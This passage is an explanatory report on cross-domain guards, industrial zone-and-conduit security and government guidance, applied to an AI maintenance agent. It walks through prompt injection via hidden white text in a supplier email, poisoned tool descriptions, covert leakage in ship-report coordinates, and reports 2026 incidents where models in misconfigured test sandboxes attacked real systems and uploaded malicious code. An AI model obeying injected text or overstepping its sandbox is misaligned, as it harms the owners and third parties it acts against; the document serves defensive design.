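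Malware usually fails this test. Suppose an attacker sends a photograph that misstates the length of a data block. A viewing program with a certain bug would use that length without checking it, overwrite its own memory and run the attacker's code. The guard decodes the photograph into a grid of coloured dots and writes the grid out as a new image. The new file looks the same to a person, but the guard has calculated the lengths itself, so the false one is gone. This works even if the guard's designers did not know about the bug, which is why the directorate considers transformation, where possible, more effective than trying to detect malware.

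The guard's own reader still has to open the hostile file, and it may have a bug too. An attacker who took over the reader could make it produce harmful output. Designers limit this risk by resetting the reader after each session and having a separate component check the new file against a strict schema.

A related technique, content disarm and reconstruction, takes a file apart, removes whatever does not conform to its file type's specification, and rebuilds it. The guard must also unpack any embedded files and treat them the same way. This technique keeps more of the original than conversion to a simple format does. But a macro, a small program inside a document, may conform to the specification, so the owner needs an additional rule to remove it.

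Transformation does not remove an attack that lies in the meaning of the text. If a guard converted the supplier's email about the seals for pump 4 to plain text, any malware in the attachments would disappear, along with comments and metadata where an attacker might have hidden instructions. The white lettering would turn black, so an engineer could see the paragraph that ordered forty replacement kits, but a language model could still read and follow it. A guard that rebuilt the email from its visible appearance might remove the white paragraph, but the attacker could get around this by using black text in the next email.

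This was acceptable in older guards because the receiving software did not act on the meaning of sentences. A word processor, for example, displays an order for forty kits the same way as a birthday greeting. A language model can act on that meaning, so the content that transformation is designed to preserve can carry the attack.

An owner can choose a reader that extracts much less. If it took only a delivery date from the supplier's email, the guard would discard the rest of the email's meaning along with the original bytes, and the false recall notice would not get through. The same method protects the ship reports. But the utility would also lose a genuine recall notice.

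### Rules for building a guard

The Australian Signals Directorate sets rules for the whole design because good filters are of little use if a message can go around them or if one fault disables them all.

A guard blocks everything by default and passes only what a rule allows. Messages must have no way to bypass the filters, so the guard has to decrypt encrypted messages and inspect them. The equipment also needs physical protection, because someone with access to it could connect a cable around the guard.

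If a component fails, the guard should fail securely, which usually means blocking all messages until someone restores safe operation. The navy would lose its coastguard reports for a while, which is better than receiving them unchecked. If people cannot do without the information, the guard should raise an urgent alarm so that they can switch to another method. IEC 62443 makes a similar allowance for plants, where the pumps must keep running if the boundary device fails.

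Filters that process complicated files should return to a clean state between sessions. If a malicious photograph takes over the image reader, the attacker loses control before the next file arrives. Larger systems should also use different operating systems and software at different stages, so that one flaw does not compromise every stage.

A guard's firewalls, central filters and audit records should each have different administrators, so that no single person can change the whole path and hide the change. Administrators should work from the high side or over a separate management network. Nobody should be able to change the settings while messages are passing through.

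One of the rules is that a guard should operate opaquely, meaning that a low-side sender whose message fails learns nothing about the security checks. Otherwise an attacker could keep adjusting the message until it passed. But Logiq warns that honest users need to know why a transfer failed and how to correct it, or they will start looking for an easier route, such as a USB stick. An owner can meet both needs by giving the explanation to staff on the high side, who then tell the sender what to change, though this takes staff time.

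### Raise the Bar and MILS

In the United States, the National Security Agency sets design rules for guards under an initiative called Raise the Bar. Its formula for filters has the acronym RAIN:

- **Redundant:** more than one filter performs each important check.
- **Always invoked:** the filters run on every message, including those from a trusted sender.
- **Independent implementations:** the redundant filters do not share the same code.
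- **Non-bypassable:** no path leads around them.

Redundancy depends heavily on independence. For filters A and B,

P(both miss an attack) = P(A misses it) × P(B misses it, given that A did).

Suppose each of two filters misses one malicious file in a hundred. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only one in 10,000. If the mistakes come from a library that both use to open files, they miss the same files, and together they still miss one in a hundred. Separate teams can also make the same mistake, especially if they work from the same ambiguous specification, so the rate for real filters is probably somewhere between these figures.

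MILS (Multiple Independent Levels of Security) applies similar ideas to building several isolated systems on one computer. It relies on a separation kernel, which the computer scientist John Rushby proposed in 1981. This small piece of software divides the computer's memory and processor time into partitions and lets them communicate only through channels the designer has approved. Ideally, each partition behaves like a separate machine. A guard could run its reader in one partition and its schema checker in another, with a one-way channel between them.

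Under MILS, the parts that enforce security must be non-bypassable, evaluatable, always invoked and tamperproof. "Evaluatable" means small and simple enough for specialists to analyse thoroughly. A separation kernel may have only a few thousand lines of code, whereas a language model has billions of numerical parameters that nobody can check in the same way. A designer who applied MILS to an AI agent would therefore have to put the enforcement outside the model.

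The Australian Signals Directorate's use of "MILS" can cause confusion, because it refers to the ordinary practice of running a separate network for each classification. The directorate contrasts this with multi-level security, in which one system holds information of every classification, labels each item, and must keep every label correct for as long as the information exists. In its 2021 update, the directorate considered this so hard to assure that Australia had not authorised any such system.

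### Where confidence runs out

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that, even with a good cross-domain solution, confidence in the checks falls as data becomes more complex, and the risk of leaking secrets or importing malware rises. It advises limiting the types of data that may pass. Designers can list every valid form of a five-field ship report, but they cannot do this for a word-processor document with embedded spreadsheets and images.

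A guard that handles complex data also cannot fully prevent hidden messages. The directorate describes the ways of hiding data inside valid data as "effectively unlimited". A guard can only reduce how much data an attacker can smuggle out in a given time.

The navy's sightings show how this works. Suppose malware on the high side can alter them before export, and the positions have four decimal places of a degree. Changing the last two digits moves a ship by about a kilometre at most in each direction, which the coastguard might not notice. Two digits in the latitude and two in the longitude give 10,000 combinations, so each sighting can carry

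log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits

of stolen information. At 1,000 sightings a day, this amounts to roughly 1,660 characters, enough for a short letter.

If the export filter rounds each coordinate to two decimal places, the later digits disappear. The malware can still shift each coordinate to one of two neighbouring values, which lets it send 2 bits per sighting, or 250 characters a day. It could also send information through the timing or order of the sightings. The guard could release them at fixed times in a fixed order, but then the coastguard would receive some of them late. Even one bit a day would be enough to report whether a fleet had sailed.

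Searching for forbidden words offers little protection against such methods, and human reviewers are bad at finding hidden content without technical help. Connections beyond the guard may also be a weakness. If the coastguard's network has a poorly protected link to a contractor, a secret that slips out to the coastguard can travel on to the contractor. The directorate calls such chains of links cascaded connections and asks owners to trace them before connecting anything.

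Approval for one use does not cover another. A guard that safely passes ship reports may be unsafe for photographs, so the owner has to assess the risks again. The directorate also suggests asking whether the organisation needs a new cross-domain solution, since it may be able to use an existing one or change how people work so that less data has to cross.

### From a box to a pipeline

The UK's NCSC originally published 13 principles for these systems, developed in pilots with public bodies and companies, but has since changed its approach. BAE Systems' *Cloud burst securing data cross domains* describes trials of the principles in two test laboratories. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* lists all 13. Three cover attacks through network protocols, attacks through content and unauthorised exports. Two more, session isolation and protection against persistent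 compromise, limit how far an attack can spread and how long it can last. The other eight concern the people involved, management, audit and accounting, authentication, data in transit, data at rest, patching and the integrity of components.

In May 2026, the NCSC issued new guidance with six design principles. According to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), the agency no longer recommends the old principles for new end-to-end architectures, but Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that it will keep using them for some time in its scheme for assessing products. The agency is also retiring its original design patterns for importing and exporting data and plans to replace them gradually.

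The new guidance, NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), says designers should start with the data flows an organisation needs and the threats to each one. They then arrange a series of functions, which the agency calls a pipeline, to build confidence in the data as it moves between areas with different levels of trust. The guidance rejects the idea that cross-domain security is "just a single appliance" between two networks that eliminates risk. For the ship reports, the coastguard might run the first transformation in its own data centre, while the navy runs the final check on its own premises.

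This partly continues earlier thinking. When the NCSC published the 13 principles, its specialist Duncan A already described a cross-domain solution as usually "a system of numerous components". The Australian guidance also allows owners to distribute the security functions over several systems. The range of uses has changed more. Besides document imports, the NCSC now considers video calls and software that calls services in another domain, where data may have to move both ways within seconds.

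The agency also intends the guidance for any organisation, including those outside defence and intelligence, that expects targeted attacks and would suffer great harm if one succeeded. The agency assumes that attackers can find or buy zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, and combine several in one attack. It revised the guidance partly because AI can help attackers discover such flaws. A filter that recognises only known malware would do little against such an attacker, but transformation and independent checks could still work.

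The approach is still developing, and the NCSC has promised practical guidance on design and technology and new patterns for transferring data. techUK's *Cross domain* invited companies that build and operate cross-domain systems to a meeting on 1 October 2026 to help shape the next stages.

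## How well has separation held in practice?

Most of the public evidence on whether separation works comes from industrial plants, because security companies survey plant networks and some national response teams publish their investigations. Very little public evidence covers guards. The AI companies' record is short, but it grew by several incidents in 2026.

### What the 13% figure measures

In September 2026, the security company Forescout published an analysis of 47,700 network segments, which are sections of a network whose devices can usually reach one another directly. Only 13% of the segments with operational technology contained nothing else, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface*. The rest also contained other equipment, such as office computers or network cameras. Kovacs (2026) covered the result under the headline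 *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*, but Forescout measured whether operational technology shared a segment with other equipment, which is not isolation in the usual sense.

The sample covered 209 organisations and more than 2.5 million devices, according to 三村's (2026) article on a Japanese security news site, *OTネットワークのIT・IoT混在で横展開リスク*. Forescout sorted the devices into four categories and counted which categories shared a segment. It did not test whether firewalls, access rules or logins worked, so the other 87% are not necessarily unprotected, as 三村 points out.

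The figure can overstate or understate how often separation fails. The operator's screen and the historian in the control zone of the water utility's pumping station would probably run on ordinary computers. If Forescout's software classed those as office IT, this properly drawn zone would count among the 87%. A segment that held only the pump controller and the safety controller would count among the 13%, even though IEC 62443 requires the owner to separate them.

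The segments with network cameras are harder to justify. Only 51 of the 2,266 contained no other type of device. The rest often included workstations and servers, and few risk assessments would give a camera and a server the same security requirements.

Forescout also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells software that finds and classifies devices on a network and advises security teams to start by keeping an accurate inventory of everything connected. It did not publish the regions, the number of organisations in each industry or the period of data collection, so outsiders cannot tell how representative the 209 organisations are. If they are Forescout's customers, they may be more careful than average, or they may have bought the software because their networks were disorganised.

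Another vendor's survey suggests that separation is poorly maintained. Claroty's *New Research Uncovers Tens of Thousands of Consumer Devices* (2026) describes games consoles, entertainment devices and connected cars on industrial, hospital and commercial networks, where presumably no zone plan included them. They make up at most about one in 450 of the 45 million devices surveyed, but across 30,000 sites that is still on the order of one per site.

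### The attack on Polish energy sites

CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, has published a detailed account of separation failing. On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, an attacker tried to destroy equipment and data at more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers. The same morning, somebody shut down part of a smaller heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 people. CERT Polska took more than three months to work out how, and published its findings in August 2026.

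In the attack described in CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), every affected wind and solar farm used one device as both its firewall and its entry point for remote maintenance. The entry point was exposed to the internet and required only a password. Many farms had divided their internal networks into segments, but the attacker gained administrator rights on the device that kept them separate. Many of the controllers behind it still had default passwords. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity.

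The owners had therefore built separation but let it depend on a single, poorly configured device. The Australian Signals Directorate's rules for guards try to prevent this by requiring that no single fault disable every check. Further inside, the attacker logged in and damaged data on operators' computers that still had the default password from installation, but CERT Polska found failed login attempts and no damage where someone had set a different password.

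At the large heat and power plant, the attacker obtained accounts with access across the internal network. Detection software on the computers blocked the attempt to wipe them, so monitoring inside the boundary ultimately protected the plant.

The smaller plant is the most useful case for judging conduits. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes the local grid operator's strict rule for its connections to wind farms. All communication with a farm's control unit had to pass through a serial link, a simple connection that carried one industrial protocol. This is a narrow conduit of the kind IEC 62443 encourages, and the farm complied. But the link ended at a mobile router, and nobody had set requirements for the router's administration interface. A second cable connected the router to the network behind the farm's compromised firewall, and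 the attacker got in through that cable.

The router belonged to a private mobile network that the grid operator managed. Outsiders could not simply join it, but its configuration let any device on it contact any other. One of those devices was a controller at the heat and power plant with a built-in modem, a default administrator password and a connection to the plant's control systems. The attacker explored the plant's network for a week, then stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Several attempts to log in to the plant's main firewall had failed, but the attacker was already behind it by then.

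The attacker bypassed the serial link, and the devices on the mobile network had never been separated from one another. The grid operator knew about the mobile network, but apparently nobody had treated it as a route from a wind farm to a turbine in another company's plant. The search for access points that Part 3-2 requires should have found the plant's modem, as it did at the pumping station.

CERT Polska surveyed other users of private mobile networks and found the same open configuration was common in Poland. It advises plants that cannot verify the security of such a network to trust it no more than the internet.

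### Across the air gap

Some owners go further and give a control network no outside connection, an arrangement called an air gap. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had one. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, still reached the plant's controllers and changed the speed of its centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

Stuxnet could spread on USB sticks. The security company Symantec traced the infections it studied to five organisations with a presence in Iran, and a common explanation is that a contractor unknowingly carried the malware into the plant. No government has published an account of how it got inside.

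The air gap blocked network traffic as intended, but engineers still had to bring new programs to the controllers on laptops and USB sticks, which formed a conduit without adequate checks. Part 3-2 advises giving temporarily connected devices their own zone because of this risk.

Classified networks have had the same problem. In 2008, someone plugged an infected USB stick into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the malware spread through classified and unclassified systems. William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, disclosed the incident two years later in *Foreign Affairs*. By his account, the malware arrived on the stick, so even a perfect guard on the network connection could not have inspected it on entry.

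### How much is known about guards?

Lynn's article is unusual because governments have good reasons to keep such failures secret. The same model of guard may protect many networks, so describing how one failed would help future attackers. There is no public series of investigations into guards comparable to CERT Polska's reports on power stations.

Owners may also not recognize a failure. Managers at the smaller Polish plant first blamed the shutdown on contractors doing maintenance, and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. A leak would be harder to notice than a stopped turbine, because a guard that leaked a few bits in the coordinates of each ship report would appear to be working normally.

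A simple calculation shows how little the absence of reports proves. Suppose that one guard failure in twenty ever becomes public, a number invented for this example. Someone who gives a certain model of guard a 50% chance of having failed, and then hears of no failure, should lower that estimate only to

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 48.7%.

In June 2026, US senator Mark Warner appeared to reveal a very large failure when he told a Senate committee that an AI model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. The model was Mythos, which the AI company Anthropic makes available only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

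*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, Associated Press, 2026) gives a more cautious version from an unnamed US official. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run a test in which Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The National Security Agency and Anthropic declined to comment. *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* (Straight Arrow, 2026) reports that Shashank Joshi, the journalist who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later warned against taking the quote literally.

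These accounts do not show that Mythos crossed a guard. They do not identify the systems or specify whether the testers began inside or outside the classified networks. A model that started inside could find many flaws there without encountering a guard. The test does support the NCSC's assumption that capable attackers can find zero-day vulnerabilities, and it suggests that AI can greatly shorten the search.

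### When AI tests reached real systems

AI companies test how well their models can attack computers, normally in a sandbox, a closed environment with imitation targets. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

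IEC 62443's distinction between target and achieved security levels fits the case of Anthropic's sandboxes well, although Anthropic does not rate them by that standard. For restricted data flow, the intended separation resembled level 4, under which a network can be isolated from others. The achieved level was close to 0, since the models could reach the internet. Ordinary firewalls can block all outgoing traffic, so a lack of capability probably did not cause the gap. The smaller Polish plant had a similar gap between the separation its owner presumably wanted and what the mobile network provided.

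Anthropic's mistaken belief was part of the models' instructions, and a model that treats its targets as simulated has less reason to hold back. A pump controller in a plant, by contrast, works the same way whether or not its owner is right about the network boundary. The models did encounter evidence that the systems were real, but Anthropic concluded that they discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four incidents.

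Correct information might not have stopped them either. In a separate test in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 with internet access, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks. A sandbox therefore needs a boundary that does not depend on what the model believes or decides.

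In October, Anthropic also changed the boundary by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites too, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

### Design, configuration and upkeep

The strongest evidence of failure is in configuration. Default passwords, an open mobile network and an unintended internet connection each defeated a planned separation. The designs also had weaknesses, mostly in how people administered the equipment. The Polish grid operator controlled the route for data but overlooked the router's administration interface. The Australian rules on administering guards are meant to close this gap.

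Upkeep is harder to judge from incidents, because investigators rarely know when a connection stopped matching the plan. In *OT Network Segmentation*, a guide from the consultancy SEQRED, Sulwiński writes that a common problem at older plants is temporary remote access for suppliers that nobody removes. He also cites figures from the security company Dragos, in which organisations with full visibility of their plant networks contained ransomware in 5 days on average, against 42 days for the industry. Dragos sells monitoring tools, and monitoring may explain only part of the difference, because organisations that monitor well probably do other things well too.

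An owner can at least check directly whether the separation works. For example, before an AI test begins, a simple program inside the sandbox could try to contact an outside server, and the test would start only if every attempt failed. The owner would have to repeat the check after each change to the network, because the earlier result may no longer hold.

These incidents provide little evidence of how well a guard's content checks withstand attack. The intruders in Poland had an easier way in than the serial link, and Stuxnet did not need a network connection. An attacker can reach the water utility's maintenance agent by email, which it accepts from anyone, without having to find a forgotten modem.

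## What do governments advise when AI is connected to a separated network?

An owner can put a boundary around an AI system or inside it. A boundary around the water utility's maintenance agent would limit which networks it can reach, which records it can open and which actions it can take. A boundary inside the agent would separate the part that reads suppliers' emails from the part that places orders. Without that inner boundary, the agent is a single zone, and the same model that reads text from strangers can also spend money.

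Between December 2025 and October 2026, government agencies published guides on AI in industrial plants, on AI agents in organisations generally, and on tests of the most capable models. All three deal mainly with the outer boundary.

### Data flows out of the plant

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies wrote the guide for plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It covers predictive models that learn from sensor data as well as language models and agents, and sorts them by the layers of the Purdue model. Predictive models typically work at Levels 0 to 3, close to the machines, while language models typically work in the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies describe this as common practice but do not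 require it.

The agencies clearly prefer that the plant push data out to the AI system and give it no lasting access into the plant. At the pumping station, the AI system would read the copy of the historian in the data-exchange zone, so an attacker who took over the AI system would have no open connection to the pumps. If the data has to travel on to the business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer through a staging area that the owner audits. A month later, the NCSC gave plants much the same advice on connections in general.

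Any new route into the plant needs approval and should run through the existing demilitarised zone or a jump host, a well-protected computer that staff must log in to before they can reach anything further in. Some equipment suppliers now build AI into their devices, which can undermine this arrangement because the AI may need an internet connection. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether a device can run without continuous access to the supplier's cloud, and to secure the right to switch AI features off. A utility that doesn't ask could end up with another connection like the pump manufacturer's modem.

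The agencies also describe how a trained model could leak information about a plant, a risk that a network drawing would not show. A pressure reading is usually of interest only briefly, but a model trained on years of readings may retain them in statistical form. Anyone who obtained the model could then learn about the plant's patterns of activity. So the utility should consider where both the readings and the trained model may go.

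### Who may act on the model's output

According to CISA and its partners, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant. The agencies also want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. In their example, a predictive maintenance system has read-only access to plant data and recommends when to take a machine out of service. A separate statistical check flags unusual recommendations. They suggest that staff put recommendations from advisory systems like this one through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes. If the AI fails, the plant must be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

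The agencies do not ban AI from changing control logic, but where an owner allows it, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, and points at which a person can step in. They warn that problems may escalate before operators notice, and that operators who depend on AI can lose the skills they need to run the plant without it. Training should therefore include checking the AI's output by other means, such as a vibration sensor or the operator's own senses.

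The agencies mention prompt injection only once, as an example of a risk specific to AI, and refer readers to their general advice on development, integration and testing. This is reasonable for a model that reads only sensor values, but their worked example of a failing generator also uses maintenance records. A contractor's notes in those records could carry an injection if a language model read them. The example's security requirements include protecting the stored data and logging changes to it, but not tracking which entries came from outsiders.

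The agencies found that international technical standards for AI were mostly written for office IT. The leading standards they list are three documents from ETSI, a European standards organisation, and none from the IEC 62443 series. An owner can still apply IEC 62443 by treating the AI system as another asset to place in a zone. But the maintenance agent would go in the business zone, where email is allowed, so SR 5.3, the requirement that keeps outside messages away from the pumps, would not protect the agent from them.

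### Least privilege for agents

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The guide advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies recommend increasing autonomy in stages, as operators learn how the agent behaves. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is necessary, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

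One of their scenarios closely resembles the water utility's maintenance agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and these actions appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal activity. The agencies call this a confused deputy, a comparison David C also used for prompt injection.

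The agencies' main remedy is least privilege, giving an agent only the access its task requires. They also recommend temporary credentials. Before the agent places an order, a central service checks that particular request, and the agent receives a credential that expires when the job is done. This protects against an attacker who steals a credential and tries to use it the next day. Checking each request also prevents a failure in another of the agencies' scenarios, where a customer-support agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only at startup.

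Temporary credentials don't stop a successful injection, because the attacker doesn't need to steal one. The agent itself requests the order and receives a valid credential for it. The agencies also recommend cryptographic signatures on commands, but a signature identifies the agent that sent a command and can't show that a supplier's email prompted it. Similarly, the coastguard's signature on a ship report can't show that the ship broadcast a false position.

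Human approval gives more protection. The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest requiring several agents to agree. Their agreement may add little protection if they use the same model and read the same email, since they could all make the same mistake. The US rules for guards require independent filters for this reason.

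### A reader without a rule

The May guide comes closest to recommending a boundary inside an agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise developers to separate agents by function and apply strict controls when one hands work to another. They also suggest defining separate roles "such as 'Orchestrator', 'Reader' and 'Actuator'". Judging by the names, one component plans, another reads and a third acts.

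But the agencies don't define the roles, and they don't require that a component exposed to untrusted content have no powers. For prompt injection specifically, they advise developers to rank the instructions in the prompt, filter incoming text for injections, and have agents consider how trustworthy a source is when making decisions. These methods all depend on a model or a filter detecting the attack. A utility could follow the advice on filters and ranking, give one agent access to both the mailbox and the ordering system, and reasonably believe it had dealt with prompt injection.

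Later advice from Australia did not close this gap. In July, ASD's ACSC (2026) warned that combining autonomy, tool access and operational privileges can create openings for prompt injection. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that ASD recommended isolating agents and strictly controlling how systems interact. Isolating the maintenance agent from the customer accounts would be sensible, but the supplier's email and the power to order parts would still be together inside the same isolated zone.

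### Containing models under test

In October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the government's new term for advanced AI. The guide responds to the summer's incidents, in which models from several companies left their test environments and broke into real systems. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred.

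The guide is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that it focuses particularly on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. These may be better at hacking and less likely to refuse than the models customers use.

Several of the technical controls resemble the rules for guards:

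- The test environment should block network access except to destinations on a strict list, and all permitted traffic should pass through a monitored gateway.
- The company should use infrastructure once and then discard it where possible, so that an agent cannot leave anything behind for the next run.
- Agents should communicate with one another only through intended channels.
- The company needs a way to stop an agent quickly, and should decide in advance which events will trigger automatic action.
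- Engineers should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the configuration.

The last assumption matters most after the 2026 incidents, because an engineer who expects an agent to stay within its instructions might treat an accidental internet connection as a minor fault. The agencies also ask companies to tell agents clearly what they may do, but they do not rely on these instructions alone.

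They want people to test these controls before use, and would let AI systems help only where a mistake could not harm critical systems. They also encourage companies to work with independent external auditors. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test their models and respond to incidents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that the leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson interprets the guide as a warning against depending on AI monitors alone.

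All ten practices in the guide are voluntary, and a company can choose its own auditor. The guide's effect will therefore depend on customers, regulators and companies' fear of another incident. In its announcement, NSA (2026) called the guide particularly important for people who defend National Security Systems, which include the US government's classified networks.

Prompt injection is largely outside the guide's scope. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. In a footnote, they count actions resulting from prompt injection as "instructed", so they do not treat them as the primary cause of such an incident. If the maintenance agent ordered forty kits because of instructions in an email, that would not normally be a control incident. The same controls could still limit the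 damage, but the agencies chose them for a danger that starts inside the boundary, whereas an injected email comes from outside through a channel the owner opened on purpose.

### Language models and classified documents

Some military users want one AI system to work with documents of several classifications, an approach called multi-level security. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) describes the US Air Force's interest in it, but the article promotes a conference session on the subject and describes an ambition rather than a tested system. As of 2021, Australia had not authorised multi-level security for any system.

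In the article, Ron Wilcom, director of innovation at Clarity Business Solutions, explains how a leak could happen. Most government applications combine a general language model with a search system that finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. If the search ignores classifications, an analyst with a low clearance could ask an innocent question and receive an answer based on a secret report. Wilcom recommends filtering the search by each document's attributes and keeping the model and its prompts inside the protected network.

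This applies Bell and LaPadula's reading rule in ordinary software before the model sees any documents, so the system does not rely on the model to keep them secret. However, it does not protect integrity. An analyst with a high clearance may read documents from every lower level, including one that a foreign intelligence service planted on a public website. The filter would correctly allow that document, and any instructions in it would reach the model along with the secret reports.

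### What the guides borrow

CISA and its partners borrow most openly from industrial practice. They explicitly use the Purdue model, demilitarised zones and one-way transfer, and fit AI into the separation a plant already has. The May guide also recommends isolated domains, but much of its detail comes from identity management and zero trust, where a system checks identity and permission at every request. The October guide builds on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, although guard designers would recognise many of its controls.

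| Guide | Boundary around the AI system | Boundary inside the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, December 2025 | Data pushed out of the plant, access through existing checkpoints, people in charge of critical actions | No specific advice |
| ASD's ACSC, May 2026 | Least privilege, temporary credentials, isolated domains, human approval | Separate roles, but no rule that a reader of untrusted content must lack powers |
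| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | List of permitted destinations, monitored gateway, single-use infrastructure | Restricted channels between agents |

### The maintenance agent under this advice

Suppose the water utility applies all three guides to its maintenance agent, including the controls meant for test environments. The agent runs in the business zone and cannot connect to the control zone. It reads pump data from the copy of the historian. A gateway lets it reach only the mail server, the stock records, and the ordering and work-order systems. It may spend up to £2,000 at a time with approved suppliers, using a new credential for each order, and an engineer must approve any work order that stops a pump.

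The email about recalled seals now does much less harm. The named vendor is not on the approved list, forty kits would exceed the spending limit, and the work order for pump 4 has to wait for an engineer. Even an attacker with complete control of the agent could not send a command to the pump controller. The outer boundary limits the damage to lost money and information, unless the engineer approves the shutdown, which could cut off the water supply.

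That approval is only as reliable as the information it is based on. The agent might report that the manufacturer has recalled the seals, which sounds like a good reason to stop the pump, and an engineer who trusted this summary might approve the shutdown. The May guide recommends that agents show where the key parts of an answer came from. An engineer who followed the reference would find an email whose visible text gave only a delivery date, and would have reason to be suspicious.

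An attacker who knows the limits can also stay within them. Suppose the attacker has taken over an approved supplier's mailbox and sends one email each week with a hidden instruction for the agent to order four kits at £450 each, for a total of £1,800. The supplier is on the list, the amount is below the limit, the credential is new and the traffic through the gateway looks normal. Over a year, the utility would spend £93,600 on seals it doesn't need. A cap on total spending or an alert for unusual orders would probably catch this, but a more patient attacker could order less.

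The attacker could instead use a hidden paragraph to tell the agent to include other suppliers' prices in its reply, or the date when pump 4 will next be out of service. Least privilege would keep network diagrams and customer records from the agent, but it could not remove access to prices and maintenance dates if the agent needs them for its work. The agent also needs to be able to answer suppliers.

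The utility could use the roles from the May guide to build an inner boundary by assigning the mailbox to a reader and the ordering system to an actuator. The actuator would not receive the supplier's email but would still need some information from it, such as the delivery date. The guide calls for strict controls on this handoff without specifying what may pass. If the reader writes a summary in ordinary sentences, the summary can repeat the instruction to order four kits, and the attack will still reach the actuator.

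## How could an AI agent be divided into zones and conduits?

The summary that carries the attack to the actuator passes from one part of the agent to another with no defined boundary between them. Part 3-2 of IEC 62443 provides a procedure for defining such boundaries and deciding what may cross them, and it does not require the assets to be physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Part 3-3 allows a zone boundary between two programs. The water utility can therefore apply the same steps to its maintenance agent as to its pumping station.

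### Five zones for the maintenance agent

The utility first lists the agent's parts. The agent has a language model, a context (the text that the model receives on each call) and a memory of notes from earlier tasks. Its tools search the mailbox and manuals, look up stock and pump readings, place orders, file work orders and send emails. The tools need credentials, such as passwords and access tokens. An ordinary program carries out the tool calls that the model requests.

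The engineers then look for every point where an outsider can get in. They already know about the mailbox, the manuals and the delivery notes that end up in the stock records. Tool descriptions are another entry point, as easy to overlook as the pump manufacturer's modem. The software puts each tool's name and description into the model's context so that the model can select which tools to call. Girrens and Wang point out that someone who controls a tool can use its description to influence the model before the tool has returned anything. If the utility installed a supplier's parts catalogue as a tool, the supplier would write part of the text that steers the agent.

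In the worst case, with no defences, one email could cause the agent to spend the utility's money, take pump 4 out of service and send a price list to a competitor.

These assets cannot all share a zone, because their security requirements conflict. The mailbox search has to accept text from anyone, but strangers must never be able to use the ordering credential. So the utility splits the model's work between a planner, which chooses the actions and never sees untrusted content, and a reader, which processes that content and cannot take actions. The utility ends up with five zones, and their target levels are invented, as they were for the pumping station.

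| Zone | Assets | Use control | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Engineer's request, tool descriptions, planner and its context | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Reading | Mailbox, manuals, stock and pump data, reader and its context | 1 | 1 | 2 |
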